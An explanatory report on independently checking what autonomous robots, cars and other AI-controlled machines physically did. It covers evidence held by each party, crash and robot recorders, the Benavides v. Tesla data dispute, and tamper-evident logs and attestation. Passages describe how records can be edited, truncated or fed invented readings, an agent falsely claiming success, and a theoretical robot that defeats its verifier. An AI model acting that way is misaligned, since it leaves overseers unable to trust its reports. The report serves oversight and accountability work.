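# Independent Physical Verification of Actions Taken by Autonomous AI Systems

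## What independent checking of a physical action involves

Independent physical verification means establishing what an autonomous machine physically did from evidence that its operator, the company running it, does not control. The machine may be a driverless car, a warehouse robot or the control system of a chemical plant. The operator normally holds the records, writes the account of what happened and has a stake in how the event is described. An insurer, a regulator or an injured person starts from that account and needs a way to test it.

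The need for independent checking has grown as general-purpose AI models have begun to control hardware. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research published up to the end of August 2026 and found that what models can act on is better documented than anyone's ability to verify the results. They count behaviour as verifiable only when evidence "outside the model's own narrative" can be used to check its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects. In the programme document *Scaling Trust* (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) asks how an AI agent could verify that a sensor reading is authentic or that a manufacturing process happened as claimed. ARIA found considerable work on parts of the problem, but no community that connects them, and a gap in funding.

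### From instruction to report

A single robot delivery can involve four companies. One supplies the AI model that plans the robot's work, another built the robot, a third operates it, and a fourth owns the office building it enters with a parcel. The robot passes a locked door, rides the lift, and reports that it has left the parcel on the sixth floor. Such arrangements may become common. The Open Source Robotics Foundation expects robots from several vendors to be the norm in all large buildings.

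*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap paper from the group Grid Robotics, divides the software of such a robot into layers. At the top, a large AI model with supporting code interprets the request and decides the next step. The middle layer contains skills, such as grasping an object or driving to a point. At the bottom, a controller runs the motors in real time. The layers pass commands down and evidence about the result back up.

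The parcel delivery goes roughly as follows. The model receives the order as text and outputs a call to a skill. The skill turns the call into target positions, and the controller turns those into motor currents, which roll the wheels and tilt a tray. The physical effect, a parcel resting on the sixth floor, comes after these steps and is outside the machine. The chain then runs in reverse, from the physical effect to text. Cameras and motor encoders produce readings, the software infers from them that the parcel is down, and the operator's system sends the customer the word "delivered".

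That word is an inference, and it can be wrong even when every program ran correctly. If the tray tilts as commanded but the parcel catches on its edge, the controller still returns a completion code. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes an operating system for robots, notes that such codes show whether an instruction ran but not whether the intended change in the world occurred. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives a similar example in which a robot arm moves exactly as commanded but misses a cup. The grasping skill reports success, while the camera on the robot's wrist shows the cup still on the shelf.

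A wrong estimate is harder to catch. If the robot gets out on the fifth floor but its map places it on the sixth, its position log, plan and report all agree, and all are wrong. Likewise, a badly calibrated weight sensor can give a plausible reading for an empty tray when something is still on it. The mistake can also occur before the robot moves. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on verifiable robots, points out that a plan can satisfy its specification when the specification misrepresents the instruction. This would happen if the customer counted the ground floor as zero and the building's signs numbered it one. Timing also matters, because a parcel left at two o'clock may be gone by five past, in which case the robot's report and the customer's complaint are both true.

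An operator's account of a delivery can be accurate but incomplete. It can leave out that the robot knocked someone over on the way, much as the robotaxi company Cruise omitted from a crash report to its regulator that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A jammed tray, a wrong map and a lie can also look identical to the customer, who sees a report marked "delivered" and no parcel. In software, someone can often check the result by reading the database back, but *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that physical interaction often lacks an independent and fully observable signal of success.

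### Who holds which evidence

No single party in the example holds the whole chain.

| Party | What it would normally hold | What that leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Requests to the model, its outputs, the model version | Whether any motor moved |
| Machine provider | Design and calibration data, firmware versions, fault codes sent for maintenance | What job the robot was doing |
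| Operator | The order, camera and motion logs, records of remote assistance, the delivery report | Whether the logs are complete and true |
| Infrastructure owner (the building) | Lift and door records, corridor cameras | What the parcel was and who sent it |
| Recipient | The parcel, or the lack of one | When and how it arrived or vanished |

The building's row often covers more than one firm. TRL-RMF's *Design Documents* describe adapters, which are small programs that translate between a robot fleet and the proprietary interfaces of lifts and doors. They mention existing adapters for Kone lifts and Dormakaba doors, and each of these manufacturers may keep its own records.

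The lift provides the most detailed evidence of any system in the building. *LiftState*, a message format in the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS), has fields for the time, the lift's name, its current floor and destination, whether the doors are open, whether the car is moving, its mode, and a session identifier for whoever has control of it. TRL-RMF's *Lift and Doors Integration* documents an installation in which the lift finishes its existing calls, switches to a robot mode, travels to the requested floor and holds its doors open until the next command. A record of the lift in that mode at floor six, with its doors open at the right minute, is decent evidence that a robot had the chance to get out there, but none of the fields shows that it did.

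Even matching two records takes some care. *RMF does not send a command to board the lift*, a fault report MrOCW posted on a robotics forum, reproduces a robot's lift request and a state message from the lift. The request gives the destination as "L03", while the lift's message, stamped about five and a half minutes later, gives its current floor as "L3". A checker would first have to establish that the two labels mean the same floor and that the two clocks agree. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends putting observations, selected actions, issued commands, measured motion and human interventions on a common timeline. This is sensible engineering within one company, but when four companies are involved, somebody has to build the timeline afterwards from records that were not designed to fit together.

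### Four questions inside one

"Did the robot deliver the parcel?" bundles together several questions that need different evidence:

- What did the software command?
- What did the machine do?
- What changed in the world?
- Who or what caused the change?

Records are the best evidence of which commands a system issued. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a property called agent nonrepudiation, under which a log entry ties together the identity of the agent that acted, the inputs and outputs of the action, and its place in the sequence, so that nobody, including the operator, can later deny or alter any of these undetected. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only what the system logged at the time. The log can permanently establish that the software issued the command to tilt the tray, but other evidence is needed to show where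 the parcel went.

Checking what a robot did means establishing how it moved, including its wheel turns, joint angles, and path through the building. The robot's own instruments provide the most direct evidence, and outside cameras can confirm the coarser movements. *Physical AI* holds that physical measurements establish what occurred. This seems right only if the instrument worked and the reading reached the checker unaltered.

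The change in the world includes changes that nobody ordered, such as a scraped lift door. *Task-State Governance* (2026) deals with AI agents that operate on-screen software, which is a much easier setting, but its two tests also apply well to physical actions. Its verifier looks for visible evidence that the agent actively made the intended change, and it checks that specified things the agent should have left alone still show the same values. The first test catches an agent that claims success for a state that already existed, such as yesterday's parcel still lying in the office building's corridor.

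An outsider's task differs most from the robot's own in that the outsider must establish what caused the result. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* has the robot check whether the system accepted its request, whether execution ended, whether the physical effect holds and whether the result satisfies the user's intent. It has no separate check for who produced the effect, presumably because the robot has just acted and takes itself to be the cause. An outsider cannot assume this, because the parcel may be on the sixth floor only because a receptionist found it in the lobby and carried it up. If the parcel is on the fifth floor instead, a different company would be responsible depending on whether the model chose the wrong floor, the machine misread its position or the lift stopped short.

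### What makes a source independent

An outside witness is a sensor, organisation or person that observed the action and that the operator does not control. Calling a source "independent" is nearly useless without saying in what respect, because a source can be independent in one way but not in another.

Separate ownership is the obvious kind of independence, as when a building owns its corridor camera and the operator does not. But if the building stores its footage in a cloud service that the operator runs, the data path is not independent. Conversely, a robot might send sealed readings straight to an insurer, bypassing the operator's servers, but the readings would still come from the operator's own sensors and carry any faults those have. A second camera on the robot provides only an independent sensor. It would reveal that the first camera was broken, but would not protect against an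 operator willing to delete both recordings.

Independence of interest is the easiest kind to forget. A recipient who owns no part of the robot, sees the result with their own eyes and reports it by telephone may still want a refund for a parcel that arrived. The building's owner may prefer that the robot be at fault rather than the lift. Witnesses with no stake are rare, but one with an opposing stake can be just as useful if the checker knows which outcome they favour. School-bus cameras in Austin, which served a separate purpose, provided outside evidence by filming driverless cars passing stopped buses.

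A single record can be independent in one field and dependent in another. OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)* describes a system in which the lift's software receives requests and publishes its own state. The floor and door position come from the lift's controller. In MrOCW's example, however, the session identifier in the request is the robot's name, supplied from the robot's side. If the lift's log shows that a particular robot held the lift, that part of the log may only repeat what the operator's system sent. A checker who treats it as the building's own identification of the robot counts the operator's claim twice.

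Engineers use the term common-cause failure for the general problem of one fault or dishonest party corrupting several sources that seemed independent. If five records all derive from the robot's estimate of which floor it is on, any calculation of the probability of delivery must count them as one. The same danger arises when the AI model that acted also judges the result. Zhu and Cai want verification to compare the observed state with the objective, and asking the same model whether it succeeded does not do this. *Task-State Governance* separates its verifier from the acting agent, so that they share no reasoning or prompts. This removes one way an error could spread from the agent to the verifier, but it does not address shared ownership if one company runs both.

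### Why proofs about the program do not settle the matter

Engineers use testing and formal verification to assess a robot before it makes any deliveries. Testing samples its behaviour under chosen conditions, while formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a model of it, follows a rule in every run. Both describe behaviour in general, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes that a high success rate does not establish that a robot complied with every constraint in a particular execution. This leaves open whether a sufficiently strong proof would make checks on single actions unnecessary.

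Results in two reports from Utrecht University limit that hope. The cleaner result is in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022). It models a robot as a program that endlessly repeats a cycle in which it reads signals at its input ports, computes for a bounded time, and writes signals to its output ports. A run is the endless stream of these input-output pairs. A property P is a set of permitted runs, and a robot satisfies P only if every run it could produce belongs to that set. P is non-trivial if some robots satisfy it and some do not, as with obeying traffic rules. The paper proves that, for any non-trivial P, no algorithm can correctly decide for every robot program whether the robot satisfies P.

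The proof borrows from Alan Turing's halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Take the rule "never enter a floor without permission". A robot that stands still for ever obeys it. Now pick any computer program, and build a robot that stands still while simulating that program a few steps per cycle, and that starts to trespass if the simulation ever stops. This robot breaks the rule exactly when the simulated program halts. A general method for judging robots would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. (For rules that a motionless robot breaks, the construction runs the other way: a law-abiding robot goes idle for good if the simulation stops.)

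The argument assumes that the robots have general-purpose processors or can hand the simulation to a computer elsewhere, and that programmers can combine any robot program with an idle one. It also assumes that P is "regular", meaning that a behaviour that violates P still does so if the robot idles first, and that if idling forever violates P, so does acting for a while and then idling forever. The property "leaves the parcel on the sixth floor at some point" fails the second condition, because a robot that delivers the parcel and then idles forever satisfies the property. The theorem therefore does not cover it, although a similar proof would probably work using a robot that delivers the parcel only once its simulation stops.

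Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's other theorem lets the verifier do more. The verifier may read the robot's program, choose its inputs, watch it for a finite time and then answer yes or no by any deterministic method, computable or not. It must be consistent, meaning that if it answers no, it would have answered no whichever test it chose. But the robot can follow the verifier's progress and wait for the verdict. It starts breaking the rule after a "yes" and never breaks it after a "no", so either verdict is wrong.

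The earlier report, *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), comes closer to judging single actions. Its halting-problem theorem assumes robots with unbounded memory, but its main theorem does not. The main theorem concerns a module that must decide, while two robots interact, whether the next message from one to the other will comply with a rule. The module has access to both robots' programs and all the relevant state. If the module is small enough to run on a robot, a programmer can build a robot that runs it on its own next message and then sends the opposite kind of message, which makes the module's answer wrong.

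The theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but not a proof about one particular robot, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest limiting the programs that designers may use. The theorems also don't rule out establishing what a robot has already done. Their constructions depend on the robot being able to change course later or consult a verdict before it acts, and neither is possible once a delivery is finished. A finished delivery is a finite part of a single run, so given an accurate record of it, checking whether the robot entered the fifth floor between 2:00 and 2:10 is a routine computation. A clean record of any length can't prove that the robot always complies, though a single recorded breach would disprove it.

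But the Utrecht model assumes the verifier has an accurate record. It defines behaviour as signals at the robot's ports, which the verifier reads without error. It does not address whether the tray tilted when the signal went out or whether the log still matches the signals, and those two questions are most of the difficulty in the parcel case.

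## Recorders on vehicles, robots and machines

A recorder is a device or function that stores data about what a machine sensed, decided and did. Investigators tend to ask for it first because it can record the time of events that no witness would notice. Few recorders can store everything, so their designers choose in advance which signals to store, how often to sample them and which data to discard. These choices limit what an investigator can learn from the recorder.

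Most recorders store data in a memory loop, where new readings replace the oldest. An aircraft recorder saves the loop continuously, so it always holds the most recent hours of data. A car's recorder keeps only the last few seconds, in temporary memory that is erased when power is lost, and copies them to permanent storage only if an event such as a crash triggers it. The UN rules for car recorders, published on EUR-Lex, use "capture" only for the temporary step, so captured data may never be recorded. The rules also require the recorder to note when a sensor has failed, which helps a reader distinguish a failed sensor from a true reading of zero.

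### The event data recorder in a car

In the United States, Part 563 of the federal transport regulations governs event data recorders. The federal road-safety regulator wrote it in 2006 to standardise devices that carmakers were fitting voluntarily. Recorders must store speed, throttle position and brake status from before a crash. They must also store the change in speed during the crash, sampled 100 times a second, along with seat-belt status and airbag timing.

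The original rule specified 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second, or about ten readings of each signal. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly 14 metres between readings at the old rate and less than 3 metres at the new one. The regulator justified the longer window mainly by citing intersection crashes, in which a driver may roll through a stop sign or run a red light well before the impact.

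No manufacturer has to meet the new standard yet. The 2024 rule set a deadline of 1 September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced it with a phase-in. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

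Part 563 applies only to vehicles that have a recorder and doesn't require carmakers to fit one, so a carmaker could avoid the new requirements by switching the recorder off. NHTSA gave that risk as one reason for the delay, although it had estimated that the upgrade would cost only $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Manufacturers and suppliers argued that the upgrade requires more than a larger memory chip. If a crash cuts the car's power, the recorder needs enough reserve electricity to copy all 20 seconds of data into permanent memory before the temporary copy is lost.

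The trigger matters at least as much as the length of the recording. Part 563 sets it at a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. This suits collisions between cars but can miss collisions with pedestrians. A two-tonne car that hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 30 km/h loses only about 1 km/h from the impact, and hard braking over the same 150 milliseconds reduces its speed by perhaps 4 km/h more. If no restraint fires, the recorder can overwrite all the data from the collision.

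Outsiders can read what a car's recorder saves because Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a retrieval tool commercially available. Under federal law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people may access it only under listed exceptions.

### Recording who was in control

A second device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), records whether a person or the software was driving, which a trace of speed and braking doesn't show. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, requires a DSSAD in cars with automated lane keeping, which drive themselves on motorway-type roads until they prompt the driver to take over.

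This DSSAD logs each time the lane-keeping system is switched on or off, and whether it was switched off with a button or by the driver steering, braking or accelerating. It also logs each request for the driver to take over and the reason for it, such as an unfastened seat belt or a system failure. The lane-keeping system may not switch on unless its DSSAD is working, a stricter condition than any in Part 563. A note in the regulation recommends space for 2,500 time stamps, or roughly six months of use. When the space is full, new entries replace the oldest.

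Such a log can establish that the car asked for help at 14:02:10 and that the driver took the wheel six seconds later, but it contains nothing about the lorry ahead. Rules for fully driverless vehicles go further. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and it makes a DSSAD compulsory (UN News, 2026). A guidance document summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes recording both time-stamped events and continuous data around a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. In April 2026 the expert group also agreed to require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

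Images would help an outside checker more than any other item on the list, because a person can look at them and judge whether the software was right about what was in the road. They also take up the most space. Car-parts suppliers have objected to data volume in general. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns of higher storage costs and compliance bottlenecks if regulators demand non-essential data.

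GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes access to the data through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. Sidley's law firm summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that the parallel draft for countries such as the United States would require manufacturers to supply the information needed to interpret the data. Without that information, an investigator may be able to read a file but not know what its codes mean.

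Neither UN text changes American law by itself. A group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to add an existing DSSAD standard, IEEE 1616.1, to Part 563. NHTSA declined, saying the request was outside the scope of its proposal and that it treats the two kinds of recorder separately. American developers can follow a voluntary practice, SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which notes that when there is no human driver, the automated system may be the only source of information about a collision.

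### How aircraft and ships compare

Flight recorders were introduced in 1958, and those on modern aircraft record more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores rudder and engine orders separately from the responses to them, so an investigator can tell a bad order from a good one that the machinery failed to carry out.

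| Recorder | Main contents | How much it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car event data recorder (US) | Speed, throttle, brakes, crash severity, belts, airbags | 5 seconds before a crash; 20 seconds as the new rule phases in |
| DSSAD (UN Regulation 157) | Time-stamped changes of control and their causes | About 2,500 time stamps |
| Flight data recorder | Flight path, control positions, engines, autopilot settings | 25 hours |
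| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and other cockpit sounds | 2 hours; 25 on certain new US aircraft |
| Ship's voyage data recorder | Position, radar, bridge audio, orders and responses | 48 hours in protected capsules, 30 days in internal memory |

Even recorders that store hours of data can overwrite evidence before anyone secures it. When a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but the cockpit voice recorder overwrote the relevant two hours. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the minimum to 25 hours on certain new aircraft.

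Who handles a recorder may matter more than how many hours of data it stores. After a serious air accident, a state agency takes the recorders and reads them in its own laboratory or a partner's. Robots have no comparable arrangement, and until recently nobody had specified what a robot's recorder should contain.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that would store sensor data and the internal states of any software that applies ethical rules, so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a wrong decision. The name mainly reflects its proposers' view that going without one would be irresponsible, since the contents are mostly ordinary engineering data.

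The 2022 draft standard by Winfield and colleagues specifies what a recorder should store for social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Another gives the number and dates of the stored entries. The remaining records hold operational data, with new entries overwriting the oldest when the storage is full.

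An operational entry can include the position the software set for a motor and the position the motor reached, sensor readings, battery level, sound, camera images, commands from a user, and a code for the robot's decision with a written reason. A separate field records the time on the robot's clock in case it differs from the recorder's. For the parcel robot, the two motor fields would show whether the tray never received the command to tilt or received it and jammed.

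The draft suggests a default of one motor and sensor reading every two seconds and at most one image every ten seconds. The new American car rule requires readings 20 times as often. At the draft's default rate, a robot moving at walking pace covers more than two metres between readings, and it could knock into someone and recover in that time.

A more serious weakness is that the draft makes every sensor, motor and decision field optional. The only compulsory items in an operational entry are bookkeeping ones, such as the time and a checksum, so a recorder could comply while storing almost nothing about the robot's behaviour. The manufacturer or operator also chooses what each decision code means. The checksum, a short number calculated from the entry, is deliberately non-cryptographic. It catches accidental corruption, but anyone who edits an entry can calculate a new checksum, a problem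 that tamper-evident logs address.

These omissions are reasonable in a first draft published for comment. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from a working group that Winfield chaired, is broader. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot that explains its actions well to users but keeps no usable log can therefore score high for users and low for investigators. Buyers and regulators can use the standard to specify a grade, but it does not itself require any product to reach one.

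### A staged accident

The Bristol and Oxford researchers also tested whether a robot's log helps people who were not present at an accident. Their earlier chapter, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), describes plans for three mock accidents with real robots and with volunteers as witnesses and investigators. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports a mock accident that was later added to the series and held in February 2024.

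The robot was a powered frame worn on the arms to help with lifting. Its black box logged 12 values once a second. Six came from muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. In the scenario, a warehouse worker, Paul, scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to work alone against advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the frame stopped his arms from protecting him, but his manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

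Two investigators who had not seen any of this inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and then read the log. For the second accident, they concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power, because all the logged readings dropped to zero when Paul fell. They were right, as the organisers had cut the power on purpose. The log supported Paul's account over the plausible human explanation his manager had offered.

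The recorder was less useful for investigating the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not used the frame to push Mike. But an unplanned fault had stopped the muscle-sensor data from reaching the recorder, so the investigators could not be confident. Even a complete log might have left doubt, because a shove can take less than a second and the recorder sampled only once a second.

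The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of power loss, but this is too strong, because its discussion concedes that an all-zero record could also mean that the recorder had failed. It recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. The investigators reached the correct answer partly because the witnesses' accounts fitted it. They also found the data hard to interpret without an expert on exoskeletons, and asked for a tool that could plot or replay it. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, though they worried that doing so could mislead them, because a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened.

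This was one small exercise, completed in a day. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written earlier work with the team on robot accidents, so he had some familiarity with the method. The exercise is still unusually useful evidence because the investigators' answer could be checked against what the organisers did, which isn't possible in a real accident.

### Recording duties in European law

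The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, makes some recording compulsory for machines, though not mainly for the benefit of accident victims. Control systems must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale, and to keep this log for five years after each upload. Machines whose behaviour evolves by itself, or that operate with some autonomy, must also record data on how their software-based safety systems made decisions and keep it for one year after collection.

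Both duties require records only so that the machine's conformity with the regulation can be demonstrated when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions give an injured worker no right to read the records. In the parcel case, however, the software log could show which version of the safety software the robot was running that day.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the system's supplier and its operator, which the Act calls the deployer. For most systems, the Act does not specify which signals to record or how often. The supplier and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides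 otherwise.

The EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI in certain products already under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Six months is long enough for a crash, which people notice at once, but it may be too short if a badly controlled plant damages a pipe or a river and the damage is discovered a year later.

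### Benavides v. Tesla

A duty to record does little for outsiders who cannot obtain the recording. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car struck an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

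Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla maintained that it did not have the data. The plaintiffs obtained a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer, and a hacker known as greentheonly found the missing data in it. Tesla then found the package on its own servers.

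Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. An outsider can't easily tell concealment from a poor search, and either would have kept the data from the plaintiffs until they found their own way to get it.

The two sides relied on different parts of the recorded data. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected obstacles ahead and had neither warned him nor stopped. Speed and pedal readings, the kind Part 563 requires, would have supported Tesla's account but would not have shown the jury what the cameras had picked up. Part 563 does not require carmakers to keep video or the driving computer's interpretation of it.

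In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said the plaintiffs had concocted a story to blame the car when the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day.

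Later that month Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. On 9 July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed separate briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending. The coalition's stated objections concern product liability and the size of the punitive award, so the appeal may do little to clarify how companies should preserve crash data.

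### What a recorder proves alone

If its file is intact and its clock is accurate, a recorder can prove what the machine's sensors reported and what its software commanded, to within the interval between samples. It stores events as the machine registered them, including mistakes such as the parcel robot's wrong floor. A camera image can sometimes reveal such a mistake, for example if it happens to show the floor number painted on the wall.

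The maker chooses which signals to record, what triggers a recording and which codes to use, all before any accident. If the designer left a signal out, it cannot be recovered later. An entry reading "obstacle detected" is the software's conclusion, and an investigator needs the underlying image or distance reading to dispute it. Where rules fix the format and guarantee a retrieval tool, as Part 563 does, outsiders can read the data without the maker's cooperation, but only for a short list of signals. For most of what an autonomous machine records, outsiders depend on the maker to explain the file and often on the operator to hand it over complete and unaltered.

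## Cryptographic proof of what a machine recorded and ran

An operator could edit a robot's log before handing it over. Cryptography can make such edits detectable and, with suitable hardware, show which software was running when the machine wrote the log. Engineers have long used these techniques on ordinary computers, and researchers have tested some of them on drones and small controllers. The techniques protect data and programs, but they don't show whether the data accurately described what happened.

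### A tamper-evident log, step by step

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short value, typically 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint of a file.

In a tamper-evident log, each hash covers both the current entry and the hash before it:

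hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed public value, h₀. Suppose the parcel robot logs four events:

- e₁ = "14:01, loaded parcel in lobby", so h₁ = H(h₀ || e₁)
- e₂ = "14:03, entered lift", so h₂ = H(h₁ || e₂)
- e₃ = "14:05, left lift at floor 5", so h₃ = H(h₂ || e₃)
- e₄ = "14:07, tilted tray", so h₄ = H(h₃ || e₄)

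If the operator later changes e₃ to say "floor 6", anyone who recalculates the third hash gets a value different from h₃. The operator can hide the mismatch by recalculating and replacing h₃ and h₄, which takes a fraction of a second. The edited log is then consistent with itself, so an outsider needs a copy of the original h₃ or h₄ to detect the change.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the operator deletes e₄ and h₄, the three remaining entries still match their hashes, and the log appears to end at 14:05. An insurer that received h₄ at 14:07 would notice, because the shortened log does not end in h₄. A lodged hash protects every entry up to that point but none after it, so if a robot lodges its latest hash once a minute, the operator can rewrite only about the last minute of the log without detection. The operator can keep the entries private until a dispute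 arises.

Hashing cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the robot knocked someone over at 14:06 and recorded nothing, the chain from e₃ to e₄ is still valid.

Many systems also sign their entries. A private key produces the digital signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, so its value as evidence depends on who holds that key. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a control system for companies' AI agents that keeps a signed, hash-linked ledger. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again, and that only someone holding an earlier export could detect the change.

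Keeping the signing key away from the party under scrutiny closes that gap. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* proposes signed records for machine-learning experiments, with the key held by a service that has no stake in the result. The paper acknowledges two ways around this. Researchers can run experiments outside the recording software, or they can write a script that prints the numbers they want and get a valid signature on those. A robot's operator could likewise run a job with the recorder unplugged or feed the recorder invented readings.

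### Which software was running

A robot's signature shows which key signed the log, but not which program was using the key. An operator could replace the approved AI model with a cheaper one, and the robot would still produce properly signed entries. Remote attestation addresses this by having the device's hardware sign a statement about the software the device is running.

The usual hardware is a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds a private key and a few protected registers. As the robot starts up, it hashes each program before running it. The chip combines that hash with a register's current value, using the same kind of chain as the log, so the final value depends on every program loaded and the order of loading. The chip can then sign the register values to produce what engineers call a quote.

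The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has an architecture for this process called Remote Attestation Procedures, or RATS. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes its three main roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares this evidence with reference values for the approved software and with the chip maker's statements about its chips. The relying party receives the verifier's result and decides what to do. In the parcel case, these might be the robot, a testing laboratory and an insurer. If the operator runs the verifier, the insurer still has to trust the operator.

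The verifier also has to know that a quote is recent, or the operator could replay one from a day when the robot ran the right software. Verifiers commonly send a random number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in the quote. Timing matters even more when a machine needs approval before it acts. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) studied communication between vehicles and roadside infrastructure, combining simulated driving with measurements from TPM hardware. It required evidence to be valid, fresh and complete before a physical deadline, and found that the interval between attestations mattered about as much as the delay in making a decision. An investigator has no such deadline, but a quote made hours before a delivery is still weak evidence of what the robot was running during it.

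Attestation covers only what the device measures. Sokolov notes that many deployments leave the AI model out of the measured state. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the robot's chip cannot measure it, and the insurer needs a second attestation from the provider.

### Proof that a particular program ran

Even a correct quote shows only that a program was loaded. The processor may never have run it, or malware may have swapped it out during the run and put it back before the check. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, designed a system to close this gap on microcontrollers, the small cheap processors inside sensors and motor controllers. Later work calls the system APEX. It works as follows:

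1. The verifier sends a random challenge and specifies a program and a memory area for its output.
2. The device runs the program from its first instruction to its last.
3. Extra circuitry watches the processor and controls a one-bit flag, EXEC, that no software can write. It sets the flag to 0 if anything interrupts the program, alters its code, tampers with its output or changes the challenge.
4. Protected code calculates a keyed hash over the challenge, the program, the output and the flag.

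If the keyed hash matches the expected program and output with EXEC set to 1, the verifier knows that, after the challenge arrived, this program ran to completion and produced this output. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls all the other software on the device. APEX needed 12% more logic cells and 2% more registers than the attestation design it extends, and it did not slow the program. Producing a proof took at most about 0.9 seconds on an 8 MHz chip.

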